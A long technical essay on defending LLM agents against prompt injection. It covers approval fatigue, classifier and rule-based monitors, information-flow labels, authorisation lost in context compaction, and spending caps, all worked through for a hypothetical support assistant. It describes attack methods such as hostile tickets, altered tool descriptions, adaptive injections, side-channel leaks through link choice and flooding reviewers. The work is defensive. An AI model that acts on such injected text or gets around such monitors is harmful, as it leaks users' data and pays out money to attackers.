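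Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who reach their fiftieth prompt quickly may also be the ones who click without reading. This difference between testers could account for some of the decline unless the vendor chose at random when each dangerous prompt appeared.

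Testers who approved the command may not have been careless, since they knew they were working in a test environment with no project of their own at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The environment seems likely to matter more, so 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on live systems. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher for per-command approval to look safe.

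The result also applies to only one kind of approval, where a dangerous command appears among routine ones. It doesn't show how often a finance clerk would refuse a suspicious refund on a screen designed for that decision.

Auto mode's 89% also needs careful interpretation, because the comparison counted only dangerous commands. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which presumably made them easier for a classifier to catch. In the stress test that Machine Heart describes, an earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The two figures are compatible, because a reviewer that recognises obvious danger can still be poor at judging whether an ordinary-looking change exceeds what the user wanted.

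Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, which it published while making auto mode the default. That interest alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between people and the classifier, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the study. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, and writes that "confirmation fatigue is real".

### Other evidence of approval fatigue

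Anthropic's usage data is weaker evidence than its experiment. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share. Claude also sometimes presents a plan, an outline of intended work, for approval. The company contrasts the approval rate for permission prompts with the 39% of plans that users reject, so people evidently do read some requests. But a user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

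Independent research also finds problems with human approval. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. People tend to describe themselves favourably in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

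People outside the software industry did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. The rate was 32% without one of the seven, a harmless call to an airport that almost everyone allowed.

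That is far better than the result for Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. But Yan described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of place, and the session lasted only about 11 minutes. Real reviewers rarely have all these advantages, especially when there is one bad request among hundreds of good ones.

Fewer prompts did not make participants stricter in Yan's other two groups, which complicates the usual advice to ask people less often. In the second group, a model screened the actions first and passed on only ten, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants still approved those seven 46.1% of the time. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that came back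 to them. Perhaps participants took a prompt as a sign that the system had things under control, or perhaps an 11-minute session is too short for fatigue to matter.

### People, models or a few selected approvals

Designers disagree about who should check consequential writes. Meta still prefers human approval and conventional software guardrails for agents with all three properties in its Rule of Two, although it warns that users may confirm warnings without thinking. One argument for human approval is that people know things that never enter the model's context window. For example, a support manager may remember that a merchant phoned that morning to report a fraudster. The company can also hold a person responsible for a decision.

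Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model, a classifier, to decide which calls to block. When it blocks a call, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier is not subject to fatigue, and its block rate in the tester study stayed flat regardless of session length. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

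Showing the second model only the fields of the request, and not the ticket, reduces the risk that hostile text manipulates it too, but gives it less information for judging whether the request makes sense. If the request is to send an email, even the fields contain text that an attacker may have shaped.

OpenAI's rule against relying on advisory checks alone covers effects that must never happen automatically. The rule should also apply to auto mode. Its classifier is more than advisory because software enforces its decisions, but those decisions can be wrong, as they were for 116 dangerous commands. Stopping 89% of accidental deletions is valuable, but if the same classifier guarded payments to strangers, an attacker could keep trying until one request got through.

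One compromise is to require human approval only for a few consequential writes. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Nearly everything a support-desk agent does falls into these categories, so its operator also needs what OpenAI calls well-chosen thresholds, which let routine work continue. Anthropic similarly advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand.

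*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce interruptions. "Always allow" settings interrupt the user less but silently widen what the agent may do. Approving a whole plan replaces many decisions with one, but the details may only become clear later. Screening by risk is the only method for which designers claim both few interruptions and high security. The survey found no product that used it, although auto mode seems close.

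If only writes above a threshold need approval, an attacker can stay below it. Yan's results also suggest that a short queue doesn't guarantee careful decisions, but it does make the other conditions practical. A company can give a reviewer some training, the relevant records and 30 seconds per request for 60 requests a day, but not for several thousand.

The approaches also work together. Code should block any action the company never wants, because a person's review would not change the decision. A model can check the remaining actions for mistakes, and people can decide the few that depend on judgement. When Hossain and colleagues let software block actions using the same kind of records that their reviewers saw, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

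### Which of the assistant's writes need a person

Suppose the support assistant sends 1,200 emails and proposes 60 refunds a day. At 33 seconds each, roughly the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewing the refunds would take 33 minutes and reviewing the emails 11 hours. The company could keep up with the refunds, but it would probably stop reviewing the emails within a week or give the job to someone who approves them without checking.

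Most of the emails answer common questions, such as where a parcel is, so the company writes standard messages for these and lets the model choose among them. Application code fills in the details from the order. If standard messages cover 1,000 of the 1,200 emails, only the other 200 contain text written by the model, and reviewing them takes just under two hours. An attacker could insert a fake support line only in those 200.

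| Write | If it goes wrong | Does it wait for a person? | What a careless approval could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard email | The sender of the ticket gets an irrelevant answer, or details from the wrong order | No | Not applicable |
| Email written by the model | The recipient believes a fraudulent message, which the company can't recall | Yes | One fraudulent message to one person with an open ticket |
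| Refund | The company loses money that it may not recover | Yes | A payment of any size |

For each refund, the reviewer sees the merchant, the order total, earlier refunds and the proposed amount, all from the company's own records. For each email, the reviewer sees the recipient and the full plain text, next to the company's real support number. When the reviewer accepts, application code executes the stored request, and the model cannot alter it.

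An attacker can still tire the reviewer. A few hundred hostile tickets could fill the queue with refund requests, with the one the attacker wants approved near the end. The application should limit how many requests one sender can add to the queue and alert a manager when the total rises sharply.

Under the scoring procedure, human approval lowers refunds and emails written by the model from critical to low, because the worst the model can do before a person decides is put a bad request in a queue. The lower level is not very reassuring for refunds, since one inattentive click could still pay out any amount, and the studies give no reason to expect such clicks to be rare.

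Order data remains critical because a standard email needs no approval. If the model picks another merchant's order, the code fills in that order's details and sends them to whoever wrote the ticket. The API key also remains critical, because an attacker who uses it directly bypasses the approval gate.

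## Deterministic rules on tool calls

Deterministic rules can check the support assistant's standard emails, which nobody reviews, and its refunds, which a tired reviewer may approve by mistake. A deterministic rule is a check in ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same request, whatever text the model has read, but it enforces only what its author wrote down.

### The reference monitor

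Computer security has relied on such checks since the 1970s. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempted access against a policy before allowing it. Narisetty and colleagues use his three requirements for the monitor as a checklist for agents. No request can bypass the monitor, an attacker can't change the monitor or its policy, and the monitor is small enough for people to verify.

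Suppose the support assistant is handling ticket 812, and the model outputs a call to `send_standard_email` with the message `parcel_delayed` and order number 1001.

1. Application code receives the call and passes it to the monitor before contacting the mail server.
2. The monitor looks for a rule about this tool. If there is none, it refuses the call.
3. It checks the arguments. The message must be on the company's list, and the person who sent ticket 812 must be entitled to see order 1001.
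4. If every check passes, the code sends the email. Otherwise the model receives an error message and can try something else.

The monitor takes the sender's address from the ticket database and never reads the ticket's text, so no wording in the ticket can influence its decision.

Each of Anderson's requirements can fail. If the company later gave the assistant a command line that could also send email, the monitor would no longer see every message. If the policy were in a folder the assistant could write to, a manipulated model could edit it. The third requirement tends to fail slowly, as people add exceptions until nobody can say what the rules allow. A second language model acting as a judge doesn't meet that requirement, because nobody can work out from its parameters what it will decide.

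### Integrity and confidentiality labels

To decide who may see order 1001, the monitor needs information about the data as well as the call. Information-flow control provides this by attaching labels to data and combining the labels whenever the data is combined. An integrity label records who could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) covers both who may read data and who could have influenced it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, because the permitted readers of combined data are the intersection of the two groups. Possible writers combine as a union, so if the same groups could write the documents, all four people could have influenced the summary.

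A model's output needs a label too. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the context window produced which word, so the cautious choice is to give the output the combined label of everything in the window.

The integrity rule bars a program that has read low-trust data from authorising a high-trust action. Narisetty and colleagues trace this rule to a model that Biba published in 1977, in which reading less trusted data lowers a program's level, and a program cannot change anything above its level. The confidentiality rule allows data to leave through a channel only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This limits what an attacker can steal, but it does not stop prompt injection on its own, because the attacker can still make the agent send misleading messages to permitted readers.

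These labels would supply the record of authorship that David C's privilege-drop rule needs, but they are very restrictive. Costa and colleagues applied such rules to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. Even without an attack, the agent completed only 37.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20.0% of Slack tasks, down from 93.3%. Once it had read one untrusted message, it could take few consequential actions for the rest of the task.

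A strict integrity rule would restrict the support assistant even more, blocking all its refunds and emails, because the assistant begins every job by reading a stranger's ticket.

### Hiding low-trust text from the model that acts

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, avoids some of this loss by keeping low-trust text away from the model that chooses tool calls. Suppose a user asks it to read the three latest emails and, if one requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar.

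1. The model calls `read_emails`, and FIDES labels each field of the result.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted fields in its own memory as variables. The model sees only their names.
3. The model asks a second, quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and software restricts its answer to yes or no.
4. The first model looks at the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a new variable.
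5. The first model passes this variable to the calendar tool without seeing what it contains.
6. Before the tool runs, code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

The policy needs an exception for the yes-or-no answer, which came from untrusted text. The exception is reasonable because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. But the attacker can still choose the answer and the details of the meeting. That may be acceptable for a calendar. It would be a mistake to ask a quarantined model whether a customer deserves a refund, because an attacker who controls the answer could get the refund.

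With GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of tasks in the four environments, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o was not capable enough, and switching to a stronger model, o1, raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other failures were inevitable because several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids.

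CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) sets the order of steps before any untrusted text arrives. A model converts the user's request into a program, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it. When a step involves untrusted text, a quarantined model reads it and returns a value. Each value carries a tag, called a capability, that records where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags before every tool call.

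In CaMeL, untrusted data can fill in a value but cannot add a step to the program. A parameterised query protects a database in much the same way. CaMeL separates instructions from data in the system around the language model, not within the model itself.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

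### Writing a policy for each task

Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts a monitor between the agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent as they do with FIDES and CaMeL. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow `send_slack_msg` when the recipient is alice". Forbidding rules take precedence over allowing rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

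A person can write these rules, but the right rules depend on the task, so Progent normally has a language model write them. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. From the request alone, the policy model allows only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack. The policy model proposes three more permissions.
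3. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. It does, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the policy model limits messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Even if this fools the policy model, the solver detects an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

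Progent accepts a new policy without approval only when the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. In AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval. That is manageable, but each of these updates relies on an ordinary approval prompt, with the usual weaknesses.

Progent checks each call separately. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *RATION* that an attack can consist entirely of permitted calls. In their example, a hostile log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. RATION, which comes mainly from the AI search company Perplexity, therefore also limits quantities that accumulate over a task.

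Before the task starts, a model extracts explicit limits from the request. These may fix an argument (e.g. the recipient of an email), limit one action (e.g. $200 per transfer) or limit a total (e.g. three emails). RATION also uses records of similar tasks to set expectations for which tools the task will use and how many calls, writes and tokens it will need. By default, it sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past tasks. Deterministic code then tracks the totals and checks every call.

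RATION blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use an unexpected tool. When a task exceeds a threshold based on past behaviour, RATION only holds the call and prompts the model to reconsider, then multiplies the threshold by 1.5. A manipulated model can repeat the call. If the threshold started at 10 writes, it would exceed 50 after four warnings. These thresholds are useful when a model has strayed from its task by mistake, but only the explicit limits restrain an attacker who controls all of the model's output.

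In coding, the most useful restriction may be on which agent holds a permission. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which fixes a coding agent's permissions before the agent opens any file. A model that sees only the user's request and the project's file names proposes the permissions, and code freezes them. When the main agent delegates work, each helper receives only the permissions it needs. The helper that runs the tests cannot edit source code, so a hostile instruction printed by a test cannot change the code through that helper. In five Python repair tasks, injected actions ran in 3 of 75 attempts with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three less restrictive arrangements. CapScope completed about as many repairs as the other arrangements.

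These systems combine a small number of design patterns, each of which forbids something different.

| Design pattern | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the whole context window | Consequential calls after the model has read low-trust text | Prevent the agent from finishing its task |
| Low-trust data in variables, as in FIDES | Showing that data to the model that chooses tool calls | Travel inside an argument, such as the body of a message |
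| A quarantined model, which Willison proposed as the Dual LLM pattern | Tool calls by the model that reads low-trust text | Distort that model's answers |
| Answers from a fixed list | Free text from the quarantined model | Determine which answer comes back |
| A program fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | New steps once work has begun | Supply values for the existing steps |
| Permissions fixed in advance, as in CapScope | New permissions once the agent has started reading | Misuse the permissions the agent already has |

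### Security and utility together

An attack success rate means little without the share of tasks the agent still completes.

| System | Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5%, 0.2% | 86.0%, 42.5% | Du and colleagues |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same | Shi and colleagues |
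| Progent | AgentDojo (part), Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% (under attack) | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7%, 2.2% | 68.3%, 6.7% | Du and colleagues |
| RATION | AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7%, 1.4% | 68.3%, 63.3% | Du and colleagues |
| RATION | DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7%, 16.5% | 80.7%, 80.4% | Du and colleagues |

CaMeL did far worse here than with o3. The weaker model may explain part of the gap, and so may the way Du and colleagues ran CaMeL, which competes with their own system. AgentDyn is harder for rule-based systems because its tasks are open-ended and the agent has to decide its next step from what it finds. CaMeL completed none of these tasks even without an attack, and attacks on Progent rarely succeeded mostly because the agent could hardly do anything.

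RATION's results on AgentDyn are much better. Explicit limits on single actions reduced attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding explicit limits on totals reduced it further to 9.1%. However, RATION learned what normal behaviour looks like from other tasks in the same benchmark. A company launching a new assistant has no such history, and its customers' requests will vary more.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

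Most of these figures come from attacks that the testers did not tailor to the defence. Many defences inside the model did well in tests of this kind, but their good results did not hold up later. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an adaptive attack, in which the injected text presented the harmful action as a routine, pre-authorised step to persuade the policy model to permit it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

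This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test used a small model and only eight user tasks from each of three environments. In one environment, attacks never succeeded even without a defence. The gentler wording may also have made the agent itself less likely to obey. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and nobody has peer-reviewed the result.

Du and colleagues used stronger attacks, which searched for effective text using knowledge of RATION and feedback from the agent. In DTap's telecom tasks with GPT-5.4, these attacks succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's own attacks. Most of the successful attacks altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each task, the rate fell to 1.2%.

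One set of these attacks also succeeded 47.0% of the time against CaMeL and 51.2% against Progent, although the attackers had not tailored it to either. Altered tool descriptions probably explain much of this too, because a policy model that reads a false description may write a bad policy. The monitors may have worked as designed, but their designers had assumed that attackers couldn't change the descriptions. A company that installs tools from outside publishers can't safely assume this unless it stores approved descriptions and rejects changes.

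### Where the guarantee ends

A correct monitor guarantees that calls comply with the policy, but whether that makes the application safe depends on who writes the policy. In Progent and RATION, a language model helps write it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its restrictions. The solver protects against this only if someone examines the policy expansions it reports. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero.

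People make mistakes in policies too, but a policy is easier to get right for an application with one fixed job than for a general assistant. The support assistant has only a few tools, so the company can write its rules once and review them carefully.

Labels can also be wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's message into a request, a system that treats everything from the user as trusted will treat the message as trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues note that in the deployed form of FIDES, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. The zero in the FIDES evaluation also depends on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

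A permitted call can still have harmful contents. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) observes that a format check covers the names and types of arguments but not whether the text they came from was allowed to set them. An error log may reasonably determine which file an agent opens, but it should not be able to fill in the field that marks a change as approved. Database commands, scripts and code changes need particular care because the receiving system will act on their contents. In CapScope, permission to run `pytest`, a common testing program, is also permission to run whatever code the project's tests import. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend running such commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything else.

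Even perfect labels don't cover information that an agent reveals through its choices. FIDES tracks data that moves into an argument, but an observer may learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read confidential data. Such indirect leaks are called side channels. CaMeL has them too, and its developers demonstrated two that work. Paul's attack on Claude's web fetch tool also used a side channel, spelling out a user's name through a choice of links.

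### Authorisation lost in a summary

A policy based on the user's request needs an accurate record of that request, but applications don't keep the record intact in long conversations. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the application has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. The product inserted the summary as a message from the user every time.

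Progent reads the latest user message to find out what the user wants. After compaction, it therefore finds a summary that mixes the user's words with text from documents, and possibly from an attacker. Fei and colleagues tested this with a payment:

1. The user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, written by the attacker, states a different account number as a plain fact.
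3. A model summarises the conversation, and the summary records both numbers.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from a summary, the policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. When GPT-5.5 wrote it, the policy allowed the payment in 59% of cases. Neither model wrote a policy that allowed the payment when working from the user's own messages. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini went on to pay the attacker in 33 of 80 trials.

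The summarising models marked the text as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that included an attacker's details from an injected instruction. The false account number contained no instruction, so it gave the models nothing to flag.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summarising cannot fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the probability that a policy allows payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *p*_A the probability for a forged one. For any system that sees only the text, *p*_L − *p*_A cannot exceed the total variation distance between genuine and forged text, which measures how well the best possible test could tell them apart. If the attacker copies the genuine style perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system must allow payment equally often for both.

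The remedy is to let the agent read the summary but give the policy writer only the user's own messages, which software authenticates when they arrive and copies word for word. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent loses all its permissions. With this protection, no harmful action succeeded in 40 AgentDojo trials in which the agent worked from a summary while under attack. The protection can't help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, because the user has then left the choice of account to the notice.

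For the test, Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write a new policy for each request, whereas Progent's own integrations write one per session. A summary can't influence a policy fixed at the start of a session, but agents with fixed policies completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 of 60 with new policies. A company that wanted a useful assistant would probably make the same change. CaMeL was much less affected because it attaches permissions to individual values. Attackers succeeded in 3 of its 36 banking trials after compaction.

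### Rules in shipped products

As of late 2026, products mostly enforce simple deterministic limits on destinations and features, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Salesforce Agentforce's list of trusted addresses. Label tracking appears to be much rarer outside research, although a deployed version of FIDES exists.

Several products let a company add its own monitor. Claude Code has a hook that runs the company's code before each tool call, and Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common frameworks for building agents. Before relying on a hook, a company should check that it can reject a call, since some hooks only observe. Claude Code's hook receives the location of the conversation record instead of the user's request. Fei and colleagues found that after every compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, reading the latest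 user message from that record returns the summary.

Codex's reviewer, Guardian, is a language model, so its decisions are not deterministic even though software enforces them. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words instead of the user's. Fei and colleagues tested the change by rewriting a saved summary to say that the user wanted a payment sent to an attacker. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later version approved none.

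### Three rules for the support assistant

The company adds a monitor that checks each of the assistant's tool calls against three rules before the call runs. The monitor takes every fact it needs from the ticket and order databases, never from the conversation or a summary of it.

1. Details of an order may go only to the shopper who placed it or the merchant who sold it. For a standard email, the monitor checks the order whose details the code will insert. For an email that the model wrote, it can't tell which record influenced which sentence, so it checks every order the model has looked up for that ticket. If the sender isn't entitled to see one of them, the monitor blocks the email before it reaches a reviewer.
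2. Because every ticket is low-trust, the model may never authorise a write by itself, with one exception for standard emails. Refunds and emails written by the model go to the approval queue. The monitor refuses everything else, including calls to any tool that someone adds later without writing a rule for it.
3. In one day, the assistant may send five emails to the same confirmed address and put two refund requests from that address in the queue. Further requests go to a member of staff.

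The first rule stops standard emails from sending out another merchant's order details, which the approval gate did not prevent. It will also inconvenience some honest people, such as shoppers who write from an address other than the one on the order. The third rule makes it harder to flood the reviewers, though an attacker with many addresses can still try.

But order data stays at critical, because the model can still read every merchant's orders and choose which standard email to send. With 16 standard messages, each choice can reveal 4 bits (log₂ 16). A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so nine emails are enough to disclose one. The third rule only spreads those emails over two days or two addresses. To end the leak, the company has to stop the model from reading other merchants' orders.

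The other levels don't change. Refunds remain at low, and the API key remains at critical because calls made directly with a copied key don't go through the monitor.

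## Payments and spending limits

The support assistant's refunds score low because a person approves each one, but a careless approver could still pay out any amount. Money is easier to limit than most of what an assistant handles, because code can add it up. A company can decide to risk $5,000 a day and enforce that figure, which it couldn't do for leaked phone numbers because nobody can price them exactly. Setting the limit is still harder than it looks, because OpenAI warns that a transfer of funds may be difficult to reverse, and an attacker can split one large theft into many small payments that each pass every check.

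### Permission to pay and authority to commit

A spending limit might not have stopped OpenAI's invoice agent from renewing a document-signing subscription, because the vendor and the amount may both have been permitted. OpenAI says an employee would instead have recognised the renewal as a new commitment and asked someone, and conventional software would have stopped because a renewal falls outside its rules.

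A payment cap limits the money that moves now, but not what a contract obliges the company to pay later. If a subscription costs $40 a month and runs for three years with no right to cancel, the first payment is well under a $200 cap, but the company has committed to paying $1,440.

OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. One way to do this in code is to let the agent pay only invoices that match an approved purchase order. A renewal without a purchase order then waits for a person to approve it. The check works only if the agent can't create purchase orders itself.

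The support assistant can also commit money without making a payment, for instance by promising a shopper $500 in an email. Whoever reviews that email is therefore deciding whether to commit the $500.

### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap: a maximum for each payment | The loss from one bad payment | Make many payments just below the cap |
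| Cumulative cap: a maximum total over a period | The total for one merchant, account or company in that period | Use up the cap again in the next period, or in every account that has its own |
| Payee list: code pays only approved recipients | Who can receive money | Overpay an approved recipient, or get onto the list |
| Refunds only to the original payment method | Who can receive a refund | Refund customers who are owed nothing |
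| Delayed settlement: a payment waits before the money leaves | Nothing by itself, but someone has time to cancel | Take whatever nobody notices in time |

The first two rows correspond to the per-action and total limits that Du and colleagues built into RATION.

Cumulative caps can fail when requests arrive together. Suppose a merchant has used $1,900 of a $2,000 daily cap, and 50 refund requests for $100 arrive at the same moment. If the code checks the total before each refund and updates it afterwards, all 50 may pass, and the total reaches $6,900. Before paying each refund, the code should check the total and reserve the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

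Delaying settlement helps only if someone checks the payments before they settle. With a 24-hour delay, a manager who looks at the refund total every morning can cancel a bad batch. If nobody looks between Friday evening and Monday morning, any refunds the assistant sent before Sunday morning will already have settled.

### Capping the support assistant's refunds

The company caps refunds at $200 each and $2,000 per merchant per day. The model's service account can act for all 400 merchants, so if the reviewers accepted every request, a manipulated model could refund 400 × $2,000, or $800,000, a day. If the company confined the model to one merchant, the same caps would limit the loss to $2,000 a day.

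Reviewers would have to accept 4,000 refunds for the loss to reach $800,000. At 33 seconds each, this would take almost 37 hours, but a reviewer who accepted one every five seconds could finish in under six. The limit of two refund requests a day per email address doesn't help much either. An attacker would need 2,000 addresses to submit all the requests in one day, and anyone who owns a domain can create that many cheaply.

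The company therefore also caps its total refunds per day. Suppose the assistant issues 60 refunds a day averaging $40, or $2,400 in total. A company-wide cap of $5,000 a day leaves room for a busy day, and code sends any refund that would exceed it to a manager. An attacker can still use up the allowance and delay honest customers' refunds, but a delay costs much less than $800,000.

Code also sends each refund to the card that paid for the order and limits total refunds to what the shopper paid. An attacker must spend $200 to get $200 back, so the most they can gain is the goods they keep. The company could still lose up to $5,000 a day, because a manipulated model can refund strangers who are owed nothing. Some honest shoppers will have closed the original card. Staff should handle these cases outside the assistant, since a fraudster would ask for the same exception.

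| Limits in force | Most the company can pay out in a day | Most one attacker can receive in a day |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per refund | No limit | No limit |
| $200 per refund and $2,000 per merchant, with access to all 400 merchants | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| The same caps, with access to one merchant | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The same caps plus $5,000 company-wide, with access to all 400 merchants | $5,000 | $5,000 |
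| All of these caps, with refunds only to the original card | $5,000 | What the attacker paid for orders, up to $5,000 |

A spending cap must limit something an attacker cannot multiply. An attacker can get around a cap per refund, ticket or email address by using more of them, and a cap per merchant by using every merchant the model can act for. They can't do this with a cap on the company's total spending, or with a rule that refunds can't exceed what the customer paid.

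Even with a company-wide daily cap, losses can add up over several days. Suppose the reviewers work through the weekend, but the person who checks the accounts does not. If the cap resets at midnight, an attack from Friday evening to Monday morning touches four calendar days and can move $20,000. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period instead reduces this to $15,000. The company could go further and renew the allowance only after someone has checked the previous total. This would limit the weekend's loss to $5,000, and the allowance would still cover two days of ordinary refunds, about $4,800.

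Budgets can multiply in less obvious ways. *Amend a mandate*, a page from the payments platform Dakota, documents an early version of its spending limits for agents. Each payee has a separate budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling. With $10,000 per payee and the maximum of 32 payees, an agent could spend $320,000. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling before a customer can add a payee.

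Dakota's customers used to change a spending limit by cancelling the old authorisation and creating another, which reset the amount spent to zero. If an agent had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the limit was raised to $20,000, it could spend the full $20,000. Dakota now counts the earlier spending against the new limit, which leaves $11,000. A second authorised person or system must sign the change, so the agent can't raise its own limit.

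With the new caps, a day of careless approvals can cost the company that owns the support assistant at most $5,000, and refunds stay low. If the API key in the system prompt can issue refunds, the company should ask its payment provider to enforce the daily limit too.

### How a shopping agent proves consent

Unlike the support assistant, which pays out its owner's money, a shopping agent spends a buyer's money, and the merchant needs evidence that the buyer agreed to the order. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this evidence. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that payment systems generally assume that a person has clicked "buy" on a trusted website.

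Under AP2, the evidence consists of mandates, digitally signed records of what the buyer authorised. A digital signature lets others check which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the service that supplies the buyer's payment details), the merchant's payment processor and, if there is one, the card network.

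AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a purchase works when the buyer is present:

1. The shopping agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed cart, a short fingerprint that changes if the cart changes.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the buyer the final purchase.
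4. The buyer approves. Either the buyer's own credential or the company that provides the agent signs the mandates.
5. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks that the hash matches the cart it signed, and the processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.

The merchant can therefore verify that nobody has altered the cart since the approval. But if the agent's provider signed in step 4, the merchant has only the provider's word that the buyer approved it.

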